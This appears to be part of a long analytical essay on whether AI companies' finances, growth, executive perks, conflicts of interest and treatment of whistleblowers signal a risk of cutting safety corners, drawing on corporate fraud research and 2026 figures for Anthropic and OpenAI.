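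In the model, fraud can become less common in an extreme boom, because investors will fund even companies with poor reports and nobody needs to fake a good one. The model also implies that fraud can increase when companies publish more information, since investors may rely on it and check less themselves.

Wang, Winton and Yu tested the main prediction in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (2010), using US companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. Because some fraud goes undetected, they jointly estimated the probability that a company commits fraud and the probability that a fraud is detected. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about a company's industry, but less likely when optimism was extreme, as the model predicts. The results also suggested that executives' short-term pay and less careful monitoring by investors contributed to this pattern.

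This suggests that the most dangerous moment for AI companies may come when investors go from extremely optimistic to merely optimistic. A developer that could once raise billions on its reputation alone would then need to show good results. Investors may already be close to that point. ABC News reports that Anthropic went ahead with its listing despite fears of an AI bubble, although it still raised a record amount.

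### What fast growth predicts

Fast growth is one of the few warning signs that anyone can check without a statistical model. To test how much a model adds, Walker (2021), in *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, used several methods to rank US companies by their apparent risk of fraud over 1993–2012. Walker then counted how many of the cases that led to enforcement releases fell in the riskiest tenth of each ranking.

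| Ranking method | Cases in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Sales growth over four years | 175 |
| F-score | 180 |
| Machine learning | 190 |

Each method flags the same number of companies, so the methods can be compared directly by how many cases they find. Machine learning found only about 9% more cases than sales growth did. Another team reported that machine learning improved on the F-score by 70%, but Walker published a critique of that paper.

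Fast growth can accompany fraud without causing it, since a company that invents sales will appear to grow quickly. Another company may grow so fast that its controls can't keep up. Ranking companies by sales growth doesn't distinguish these two from each other or from an honest company with a popular product. An outsider can partly rule out invented sales at an AI developer if its customers and cloud partners report matching payments in their own accounts.

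The ranking by sales growth predicted fraud poorly after 2002 for the fastest-growing 1% of companies. One likely reason is that many companies get there through a merger or by starting from almost no sales. Executives who fake growth may also have learned after Enron to avoid standing out. The risk of fraud doesn't keep rising with growth. Anthropic and OpenAI are growing fast enough to be among the very fastest growers, where this warning sign has worked worst.

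Growth can also lead to failure without any dishonesty. *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2018) followed US banks from 1973 to 2014. Banks whose lending grew fastest over three years had lower stock returns over the next three years than the slowest-growing banks. They also became less profitable and set aside more money for bad loans. Mergers didn't explain the difference, and stock analysts didn't predict it. The researchers concluded that the banks and their investors had underestimated the risk of the new loans.

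Something similar might go wrong at an AI company acting in good faith. A bank earns fees and interest on a new loan well before it learns whether the borrower will repay. An AI developer likewise earns revenue from new customers before it learns how they will use a model or how the model will behave in their systems. Early results look good in both cases, which makes it harder for a cautious employee to argue for slowing down. Banks made this mistake despite having decades of data on bad loans, so an AI developer with less data to learn from may be even more likely to make it.

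### The dispute over stock pay

Jensen expected pay in shares and options to make overvaluation more dangerous. Accounting researchers disagree about whether it does.

*Why Do Corporate Managers Misstate Financial Statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) studied companies that restated their accounts after the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Misstatements were much more likely when the chief executive had very large holdings of in-the-money stock options, meaning options that could already be exercised at a profit. They were also more likely when a company was raising new debt or shares, or when its loan terms required profits to stay well above its interest bill.

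*Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) compared companies that the SEC accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups of companies that it hadn't accused. The researchers measured executives' stakes in several ways and found no consistent link with fraud.

One of the two studies counted restatements and found an effect in options that were already very profitable, while the other counted fraud accusations and included ordinary shares. The fraud study had only about 50 accused companies, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But a larger study, *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010), matched companies more carefully and also found no sign that bigger stakes led to more irregularities; if anything, it found fewer. This evidence puts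 the likelihood ratio for stock pay not much above 1.

This sign would be hard to use at Anthropic anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was worth $183 billion in December 2025, so almost anyone who received options before then has a large profit on paper. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though most probably hold far less. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of this wealth still depends on the share price.

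Dario Amodei responded to these concerns on the day of the listing, saying that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, adding that the listing had made the company financially stronger. Financial strength does help, because a company with plenty of cash can better afford a delay. But his promise is weak evidence that Anthropic will resist pressure, since any chief executive would say the same.

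### What the latest accounts show

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) report Anthropic's figures from its prospectus. OpenAI's figures are less certain. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) attributes them to documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. OpenAI's valuation is from Fortune (2026).

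| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Latest valuation | $1.75 trillion (November 2026) | $852 billion (before June 2026) |
| Valuation divided by annualized revenue | About 26 | About 21 |

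The adjusted margins leave out stock pay. Including stock pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion and another $2.6 billion of stock pay, for a total of about $13.5 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. But accounting differences can't explain a gap this large, with OpenAI losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic close to breaking even.

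Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was only $693 million. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and the lender can exchange the loan for 1% of the company. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $500 billion, that 1% becomes worth $5 billion. The company then has to record a $4 billion loss, even though no cash has left it and nothing has gone wrong in the business.

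The $80.7 billion therefore reflects a rising valuation rather than distress, as do the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter and most of the $42 billion net loss in 2025. Anthropic's operating loss was $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' account of a draft filing, cited by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first nine months of 2026, the operating loss was $1.26 billion.

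Annualized revenue needs similar care, because a company usually calculates it by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12, so one good month or a change of method can move it by billions. In September 2026, media reports based on information given to investors put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. In October, OpenAI told investors that it was close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the higher figure to OpenAI, while Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, explains the gap by different counting methods. The gap is a reason to prefer quarterly revenue, but it is not evidence of a misstatement, since no regulator has found that anyone misled investors.

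OpenAI's listing would settle some of these questions, but the company had published no prospectus by late November 2026. Altman says he is waiting until 2027 for safety reasons. In June, however, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described reports that he was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Both reasons could be true. Waiting for a higher price would be ordinary business, so the delay is only modest evidence that OpenAI puts safety first.

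### Promises to suppliers

AI companies reserve computing power years ahead, and these contracts may put more pressure on them than their current losses do. Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion when it updated its prospectus on November 2. Nearly all of that is for computing and infrastructure, and Rijo says the payments stretch over about two decades.

Anthropic can't easily back out of its spending commitments. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade with six partners. Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of that or had to pay it regardless of how much computing it used. Under one contract, according to the filing, "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

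Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop buying, and nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers. The company also lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters through price cuts and discounts. If customers left for a rival's newer model, revenue could fall within weeks while its bills stayed the same. Managers would then have a strong reason to release the next model quickly.

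There is also a good case for long contracts. Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing that it had to rent at short notice, which costs much more than reserving it in advance. A company that never reserved capacity would have higher costs and might come under more pressure, at least while demand is strong.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to check because it hasn't published a prospectus. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but outsiders don't know how much of that was binding or how much has changed since.

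### Suppliers that are also investors

Several suppliers own part of the companies that buy from them. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the cloud company's data centers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue. Other investors may then value the developer more highly because of its growth, which lets the cloud company report a profit on its stake. Both businesses look stronger, though little money has come from anyone else.

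Amazon's dealings with Anthropic have some of these features. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors, and Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon. Amazon also raised the recorded value of its stake by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind. Google is also an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and sells it computing power. In 2025, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire AMD shares as OpenAI bought AMD's chips.

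These deals are legal and often sensible. A supplier that expects a customer to succeed may accept shares as part of the deal, and Anthropic's revenue is now much too large for its suppliers' investments to explain. But a setback at one company could spread to others. A separate company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to capefearadvisors, and might have to pay if Anthropic couldn't.

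Suppliers matter for safety if they would object to a delayed release. Amazon and Google have no general votes at Anthropic, but they can influence its decisions through contracts, prices and access to scarce chips. Even a rival like Musk's xAI can have a stake in Anthropic's growth, because Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity from it through 2029. Dina reports, however, that these agreements are easier to cancel than most.

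### Why growth cannot rank AI companies

Walker's ranking compared companies across the whole US stock market, where most grow slowly. Among AI developers, nearly all reliable companies and nearly all unreliable ones would show the same sign. The sign's likelihood ratio among them is therefore close to 1, even if it is much higher for companies in general.

Total revenue at Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba grows at a more normal rate, but most of it comes from advertising or online shopping. Their accounts don't show how fast the AI business is growing or how hard managers are pushing it. A ranking by total revenue growth would give Google DeepMind a better score than Anthropic because Alphabet also sells advertisements.

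Growth can still inform the starting estimate for the whole group. Someone who takes Jensen and the bank study seriously might put the starting chance of a serious safety failure in a given year nearer to 30% than 10%. They shouldn't then count growth again when comparing the companies.

### Measures that might separate them

**Fixed commitments against cash.** An outsider can compare the payments a company can't avoid with the money it has available. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line, and its total commitments were about six times that. NPR reports a further $81.3 billion in proceeds from the listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Even if all of that went to the company, its commitments would still be 3.5 times its available money.

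Annual payments are more informative than the total. If Anthropic has to pay 80% of the $518 billion in equal parts over ten years, it would owe about $41 billion a year, or roughly 60% of its current annualized revenue. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as new data centers open. Notes to audited accounts often show how much falls due in each of the next five years, which would allow a better estimate.

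A company that will run out of money without another funding round has to keep investors impressed. Anthropic does well on this measure. Mowshowitz calculates from its prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI seems to depend on investors much more. Blake, citing the Financial Times, reports an internal projection that OpenAI will spend about $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. If OpenAI raised all of that at once by selling shares at its $852 billion valuation, the new investors would own about 25% of the company, or about 40% at half that valuation. Existing owners, including employees, therefore have a lot to lose if investors become less enthusiastic. The projection may be out of date, because revenue has grown quickly since the spring.

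| Company | Main source of money for AI | Fixed commitments | Dependence on new investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | About $895 billion | Low for now |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | About $1.4 trillion by Altman's 2025 figure, binding share unknown | High |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's other businesses | Included in Alphabet's accounts | Very low |
| Meta | Advertising | Included in Meta's accounts | Very low |
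| xAI | SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in June 2026 | Included in SpaceX's accounts | Depends on SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Began with money from its founder's hedge fund | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Included in Alibaba's accounts | Low |

Unlike growth, these measures differ between the companies. Anthropic has huge fixed commitments but little immediate need for investors, while OpenAI seems to have both huge commitments and an immediate need for investors. Meta and Google DeepMind are under little financial pressure of either kind, though they may still be desperate to catch a rival. Nobody has tested whether these measures predict safety failures at AI companies. Similar pressures had only small measured effects on injuries and recalls in other industries, so a bad score should raise the estimated risk of a safety failure only slightly.

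**Releases timed to funding events.** A company might rush out a model to impress investors before a share sale. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within two weeks around the start of June 2026, both companies warned about AI's dangers, released their most powerful models yet and filed draft listing papers.

AI companies release models so often that some releases will inevitably fall close to a funding event, even if the timing looks suspicious. If a company releases six major models a year at random times, there is a nearly 40% chance that at least one will come within two weeks of any given funding event. An outsider should therefore check whether the company spent less time on testing when it was raising money. Useful evidence includes how long outside testers had with the model and whether the model report came out late.

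Testing times sometimes become public. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days, and OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That explanation is plausible, but it would be less convincing if the shortest tests repeatedly came just before funding rounds. If a company delayed a model for more testing shortly before a share sale, that would be much stronger evidence of reliability than any statement by its chief executive about pressure.

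Anthropic may soon face a similar test as a listed company. It warned in its prospectus that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy, defined as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching that threshold would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules delay a model, outsiders will be able to see whether Anthropic accepts the delay or rewrites the policy.

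## Look at prestige spending and the leader's personal conduct

Chief executives under the same financial pressure may behave very differently, and a company's accounts don't show how its own chief executive is likely to behave. Researchers have looked for clues in how chief executives travel, where they live, whether they have broken the law and how large their signatures are. Some of these clues involve prestige spending, which displays status more than it serves the business. The main studies measure share prices or accounting outcomes, so their relevance to safety is uncertain.

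### Company jets

*Flights of Fancy* (Yermack 2004, published in a journal in 2006) followed 237 large US companies from 1993 to 2002. Shares in companies that disclosed executives' personal use of company planes returned about 4.5 percentage points a year less than expected, after adjusting for the market and the type of stock. For the median company, the shortfall was roughly $300 million a year, far more than the flights cost.

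To check the result, Yermack estimated the gap in 48 ways, varying the benchmark, the definition of personal use and the statistical method. All 48 estimates were negative, with an average gap of 3.7 points, and 37 were statistically significant at the 10% level. The result doesn't depend on one method, though all 48 estimates use the same companies.

About 78% of the companies had a plane, and those that disclosed no personal trips did no worse than the market, so owning one was not a warning sign. Marginal Revolution's *Are corporate jets a waste of money?* (2017) quotes a later study which found that business flights improved performance, especially at companies whose managers needed information that is hard to gather remotely. The economists Rajan and Wulf also reject the view that perks are simply managerial excess, but one of their own examples fits that view better. NorthWestern, a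 utility short of cash, planned to spend $450,000 in 2003 on a jet for its new chief executive, and it filed for bankruptcy that September.

Companies beat the market by almost five percentage points in the year before they first disclosed personal flights, then trailed it by eight the next year. Luck may explain some of this, since a board may grant the perk after a lucky run that would have ended anyway. But returns stayed poor in later years, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. Yermack suggests that executives who take large perks may also tolerate waste elsewhere in the company, and found some support for this in sales per employee.

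None of this shows that personal flights predict fraud, because the most striking stories come from companies that were already notorious, and people rarely collect similar stories about sound ones. For example, at the 2004 fraud trial of John Rigas, who founded the cable company Adelphia, prosecutors alleged that he twice sent a company plane to deliver a Christmas tree to his daughter, the second time because the first tree was unsuitable.

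### Mansions, headquarters and stadiums

Liu and Yermack (2007), in *Where are the shareholders' mansions?*, located the homes of 488 chief executives of S&P 500 companies. Of the 165 executives who had bought their homes after taking the job, 25 had bought one with at least 10,000 square feet of floor space or 10 acres of land. Three years after the purchase, the shares of those 25 executives' companies trailed those of the other buyers' companies by about 41 percentage points.

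That very large gap is based on only 25 houses. Liu and Yermack also tested distance from the office, location beside a golf course or on the waterfront, and whether the house was newly built, and found no significant effect of any of these. With that many measures, one could appear significant by chance. Two of the 25 companies had accounting scandals soon after the purchase, but that means little without knowing how many of the other buyers' companies did.

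An expensive house reveals little about the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, because they are all founders. In the fullest version of the analysis, a very large home predicted returns about 2% a month lower, but the effect disappeared when the chief executive belonged to the company's founding family. Liu and Yermack expected this, because they interpret a mansion as a sign that an executive has come to feel safe from dismissal, and a founder usually felt safe already.

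Evidence on showpiece headquarters is thin. Liu and Yermack cite a 1995 study by Ghosh, Rodriguez and Sirmans, which found that share prices fell 1.5% when companies announced moves that seemed mainly intended to give managers more luxurious offices. The study covered 42 moves and measured how investors reacted to the news, not whether the companies later failed.

The evidence on stadium names is even weaker. Enron and Adelphia both bought naming rights shortly before they collapsed, but dozens of banks, airlines and insurers that bought them are still in business. There seems to be no good estimate of how often companies that buy naming rights later commit fraud, compared with similar companies that don't buy them.

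### A dishonest leader or a lax organization

Lavish spending might mean that the leader is dishonest, or that he or she runs a company where nobody watches costs and rules closely. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) tried to separate these explanations in *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*. They ran background checks on executives and recorded their legal infractions, from traffic violations to domestic violence, and their ownership of expensive cars, boats and houses.

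The two measures predicted different problems. Chief executives and finance chiefs with legal records were more likely to be named personally in an enforcement release for fraud. But a chief executive's record didn't predict honest accounting errors or fraud by colleagues, as you would expect if a record reflects one person's respect for rules.

Executives who owned luxury goods were no more likely than frugal ones to commit fraud themselves. But fraud by other insiders and unintentional errors were both more common at companies with a big-spending chief executive, and the difference grew the longer that person stayed in charge. Over the same years, these companies tended to appoint big-spending finance chiefs, increase executives' stock incentives and weaken the board's monitoring, so a chief executive's luxury spending seems to be a sign of loose control.

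| | Chief executive with a legal record | Chief executive who owns luxury goods |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by the chief executive | More likely | No difference found |
| Fraud by other insiders | No difference found | More likely |
| Unintentional errors | No difference found | More likely |
| Change over the chief executive's tenure | Not the main finding | Risk grows |

Loose control may matter more for safety than personal dishonesty. A team can cause a disaster by running a dangerous test carelessly or failing to report a bad result, even if the chief executive never lies. If the finding applies to AI companies, the useful evidence is how the company changes under its leader, such as whether each new appointee is less willing to object than the last. Outsiders can look for those changes directly, without estimating the value of the leader's possessions.

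The study has serious limits. Background checks are expensive, so the samples were small, and companies with fraud or errors were heavily overrepresented in them. The researchers could study only misconduct that the SEC caught. Careless companies may also hire big spenders, in which case the leader didn't create the culture. Davidson and colleagues tried several methods to deal with the last two problems and got similar results.

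Luxury also doesn't distinguish well between billionaires. The definition separates a frugal executive from an extravagant one when both earn a few million dollars a year, but an Anthropic co-founder can easily afford almost any house. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Keeping that pledge would be good evidence that they are generous, but only weak evidence that Anthropic controls its models carefully.

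### Signatures, photographs and pay gaps

Narcissists have a grandiose view of themselves and need admiration. Few chief executives will fill in a personality questionnaire, so researchers usually infer narcissism from public information.

In *CFO Narcissism and Financial Reporting Quality*, Ham, Lang and colleagues (2017) used the size of finance chiefs' signatures on notarized documents as a measure of narcissism. According to Maryland Smith Research (2018), they studied more than 500 people, drawing a rectangle around each signature and dividing its area by the number of letters in the name. Larger signatures were associated with more earnings manipulation, weaker internal controls and more restatements. The pattern also appeared when a company replaced one finance chief with another, so it doesn't come only from differences between companies.

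Ham and colleagues also ran experiments in which narcissism predicted misreporting, and signature size predicted misreporting indirectly, through its link to narcissism. The experiments make their work stronger than most research in this field. But Ham told Olin Business School that the purpose wasn't to promote signature size as a measure of narcissism. The size of an executive's signature may also depend on habit, culture or the space on the form.

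A more popular measure comes from a 2007 study by Chatterjee and Hambrick. It combines the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how often press releases mention them, the gap between their pay and that of the next-best-paid executive, and their use of words like "I" in interviews. *Narcissism at the CEO-TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) reports that the study linked high scores to more and larger acquisitions and to extreme results, both good and bad. Later researchers scored S&P 500 chief executives on 15 indicators and found more enforcement releases at companies whose leaders scored high. But those indicators included chairing the board, personal use of company jets and the number of acquisitions, so the score could predict fraud because it measures the leader's power, regardless of personality.

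The popular index performed badly when other researchers tested it. They asked 601 people to play a chief executive and make the choices that the index measures, such as which photograph to print. The participants then filled in a standard narcissism questionnaire. The correlation between their index and questionnaire scores was 0.26, so the index accounted for about 7% of the variation in questionnaire scores (0.26 squared). Among 97 real managing directors, the correlation was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance.

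The experiment also showed that success can change the score, because players gave themselves more prominence after a simulated good year than after a bad one, though the managing directors did the reverse. If a company's results affect how its leader appears in the annual report, an outsider can't learn much from a large photograph about what the leader will do next.

Studies disagree about whether narcissistic leaders help or harm company performance. Three researchers at the Prague University of Economics and Business combined 124 studies and could not settle the question. They think unreliable measures may explain much of the disagreement. They also note that a leader's confidence can help in a crisis but can turn into excessive risk-taking and a refusal to listen.

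These measures work especially badly at AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, and OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 put Sam Altman's pay at about $76,000. Both would look modest on a pay-gap measure, but founders get rich in ways other than salary, so the measure doesn't show how they see themselves. Newspapers also choose which photographs to print, so a chief executive's fame partly reflects public interest in AI.

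An outsider shouldn't try to diagnose these people. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to give a professional opinion on public figures they haven't examined, and a journalist or regulator has even less basis for one. A diagnosis would add little anyway. Punishing people who bring bad news is a warning sign whether the leader does it because of narcissism, stress or bad advice.

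### What outsiders could see at FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX is the best-known recent case of prestige spending at a company with almost no controls. In 2021 it agreed to pay $135 million over 19 years to put its name on the Miami Heat's basketball arena. Its Super Bowl advertisement in February 2022 starred the comedian Larry David as a man who dismisses the wheel, the fork and finally FTX. Corporate Board Member's *When Creators Build Cults* argues that the advertisement ridiculed the company's skeptics.

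FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Reuters then found property records showing that FTX, its senior executives and the parents of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had bought about $121 million of property in the Bahamas. A spokesman for the parents said they had been trying to return their property to the company.

Corporate Board Member describes FTX as having no finance chief, no board of directors and untrustworthy accounts. John Ray, who took over as chief executive and had earlier managed Enron's liquidation, told the bankruptcy court that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, and that supervisors had approved payments by replying with emojis in a chat. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. He had admitted making mistakes but denied defrauding anyone.

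FTX's arena deal and Super Bowl advertisement were poor warning signs. Four cryptocurrency companies bought national Super Bowl advertisements in 2022: FTX, Coinbase, Crypto.com and eToro. Only FTX collapsed. Crypto.com survived even though it had also bought the naming rights to an arena in Los Angeles, reportedly for $700 million, about five times what FTX promised in Miami. The cryptocurrency lenders Celsius and BlockFi did not advertise at the Super Bowl, and both went bankrupt the same year.

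Bankman-Fried's personal habits were misleading. He drove a Toyota Corolla and was famous for sleeping on a beanbag chair, but he lived in a penthouse that FTX had bought for about $30 million. A leader can easily appear frugal, especially when the company pays for their housing.

The better warning was a conflict of interest. Bankman-Fried owned most of both FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that did business on the exchange. This was public knowledge, as was the fact that large investors had funded FTX without getting board seats. FTX insisted that Alameda got no special treatment. At Bankman-Fried's trial, prosecutors showed that FTX's software had let Alameda, unlike other customers, withdraw billions of dollars it didn't have.

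The conflict of interest alone didn't prove fraud, and many young companies have weak boards. But unlike the arena naming deal, it gave outsiders a reason to ask who, apart from Bankman-Fried, could check how FTX treated Alameda, and nobody independent could.

### Why data centers are a poor measure of prestige

The most visible spending at AI companies is on data centers, and leaders boast about them. In July 2025, Zuckerberg announced that one planned site would be as large as a significant part of Manhattan. Status may well influence such decisions, but developers also need data centers to train and run models, so a site's size doesn't show how much of the spending was for display.

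A rough test for prestige spending is whether anyone else would pay to use the asset. A company can't easily rent out a chief executive's trophy office for what it cost, but xAI has found a rival, Anthropic, willing to pay for its computing capacity. A data center can still be a terrible investment, but that is a reason to examine the company's financing rather than its leader's vanity.

Advertising doesn't separate the companies either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all advertised AI products during the Super Bowl in February 2026.

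### Leaders' perks and outside interests

Listed US companies must disclose most executive perks in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. They must also disclose dealings above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative has a material interest. These dealings include a relative's job at the company. The rules now cover Anthropic and SpaceX, as well as Alphabet and Meta. For OpenAI, outsiders mostly depend on the nonprofit's tax filings, court records and journalism.

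Disclosed perks can be misleading warning signs. Meta pays for Zuckerberg's personal travel on private aircraft, which would count against it on Yermack's measure, and in 2023 it raised his annual security allowance from $10 million to $14 million. Meta says he needs the protection because of threats that come with his job, which is a reasonable explanation for someone so recognizable. Alphabet also pays for the security of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Meta's shares rose more than tenfold between its 2012 listing and the end of 2025.

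Outside interests probably deserve more attention, because they can give a leader a personal reason to prefer one decision over another.

| Company | Documented interest | Reply or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman was a large shareholder in Reddit when OpenAI agreed a data deal with it in 2024 | The announcement disclosed his stake and said another executive led the deal and independent directors approved it |
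| Anthropic | Holden Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, joined in early 2025 to work on safety planning | Karnofsky has disclosed the marriage publicly |
| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with outside investors | Alphabet controls both |
| Meta | Company-paid security and private flights for Zuckerberg | Meta says his role makes them necessary |
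| xAI | Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 | Musk said the merger would help put data centers in space |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng also controls the hedge fund that financed it | Little public record of the terms |
| Alibaba | Its founders bought aircraft for business and personal use, and the company pays some running costs | Alibaba says it pays only for business use |

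None of these facts shows wrongdoing, and the list is longer for companies that disclose more. For each one, an outsider can ask whether the company disclosed the interest before someone else did, whether the leader stayed out of the decision, and who approved it. OpenAI's Reddit deal does well on all three questions.

OpenAI handled another arrangement worse. Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him in 2023, said in 2024 that he had not told the board he owned it. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in his name to set it up quickly, that it had always meant this to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. It removed him as owner in 2024. If Toner is right, the lack of disclosure matters more than the money, because a board can't manage a conflict of interest it doesn't know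 about.

Altman has many other investments. In January 2026, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that he co-founded. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said in 2024 that Altman followed the company's conflict policies and was open about his investments. Outsiders can't fully check that without a prospectus.

Musk's interests overlap even more. In June 2024, CNBC reported on emails in which Nvidia staff said Musk had told them to send chips reserved for Tesla to his private companies X and xAI first. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips, so they would have sat in a warehouse. Even if that is true, Tesla's other shareholders had to rely on the judgment of someone who would gain from the switch.

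In 2018 Musk paid $20 million and stepped down as Tesla's chairman to settle SEC claims that he had misled investors by posting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He neither admitted nor denied the claims, and in 2023 a jury found him not liable to investors over the same posts. Because the case concerned the accuracy of his public statements, it is more relevant than a speeding ticket and gives some reason to check xAI's safety claims more carefully.

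A conflict of interest matters for safety mainly when it affects decisions about danger. Altman's stake in Reddit gave him little reason to release a risky model early. Karnofsky's marriage might make colleagues less willing to criticize his safety plans, or it might make management more willing to listen to safety staff. An outsider who doesn't know which is true should not change the estimate.

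No one has measured a likelihood ratio linking any of these signs to AI safety. A ratio close to 1 seems right for a founder's houses, flights or fame. A ratio of 1.5 might be reasonable for a conflict of interest that bears on safety decisions and that the leader hid from the board. Clear evidence that the leader had misled directors about a danger would justify a much higher ratio.

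## Read what employees report and how they are treated

Evidence that a leader misled the board about a danger usually has to come from someone inside the company. Employees see test results, skipped checks and arguments that never appear in a model report. Outsiders can learn from what employees disclose and from how the company treats them afterward.

### Who uncovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it, and this was not always the person best known for doing so. For example, they credit Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee known as its whistleblower.

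In 64 cases, the company's managers or directors revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and ordinary employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14% |
| Stock analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
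| SEC | 7% |
| Customers and competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Journalists exposed 24% of the frauds when bigger frauds counted for more. Employees and industry regulators are good at exposing fraud because they come across evidence in their normal work, while short sellers have to look for it. Access to inside information made someone about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when bigger frauds counted for more.

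Financial rewards also encourage employees to report fraud. Under US law, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards didn't seem to encourage baseless claims.

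Most employees who speak out get no reward and suffer serious consequences. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost much of their responsibility. One was George Galatis, an engineer at the nuclear operator Northeast Utilities, who ran into misconduct while trying to uphold safety standards. He appeared on the cover of Time magazine and later said he wouldn't speak out again.

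Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed it. Outside evaluators who test AI models may face a similar risk, since they depend on the developers for access.

An outsider should take only slight reassurance from a lack of employee complaints. Employees were the first to expose only 26 (12%) of the 216 frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, so in the other 88% no employee had spoken out first. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.88 at best, which lowers a 10% chance of fraud to about 9%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the sample includes only discovered frauds. On the other hand, Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists who exposed frauds.

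### Why a quiet hotline is no reassurance

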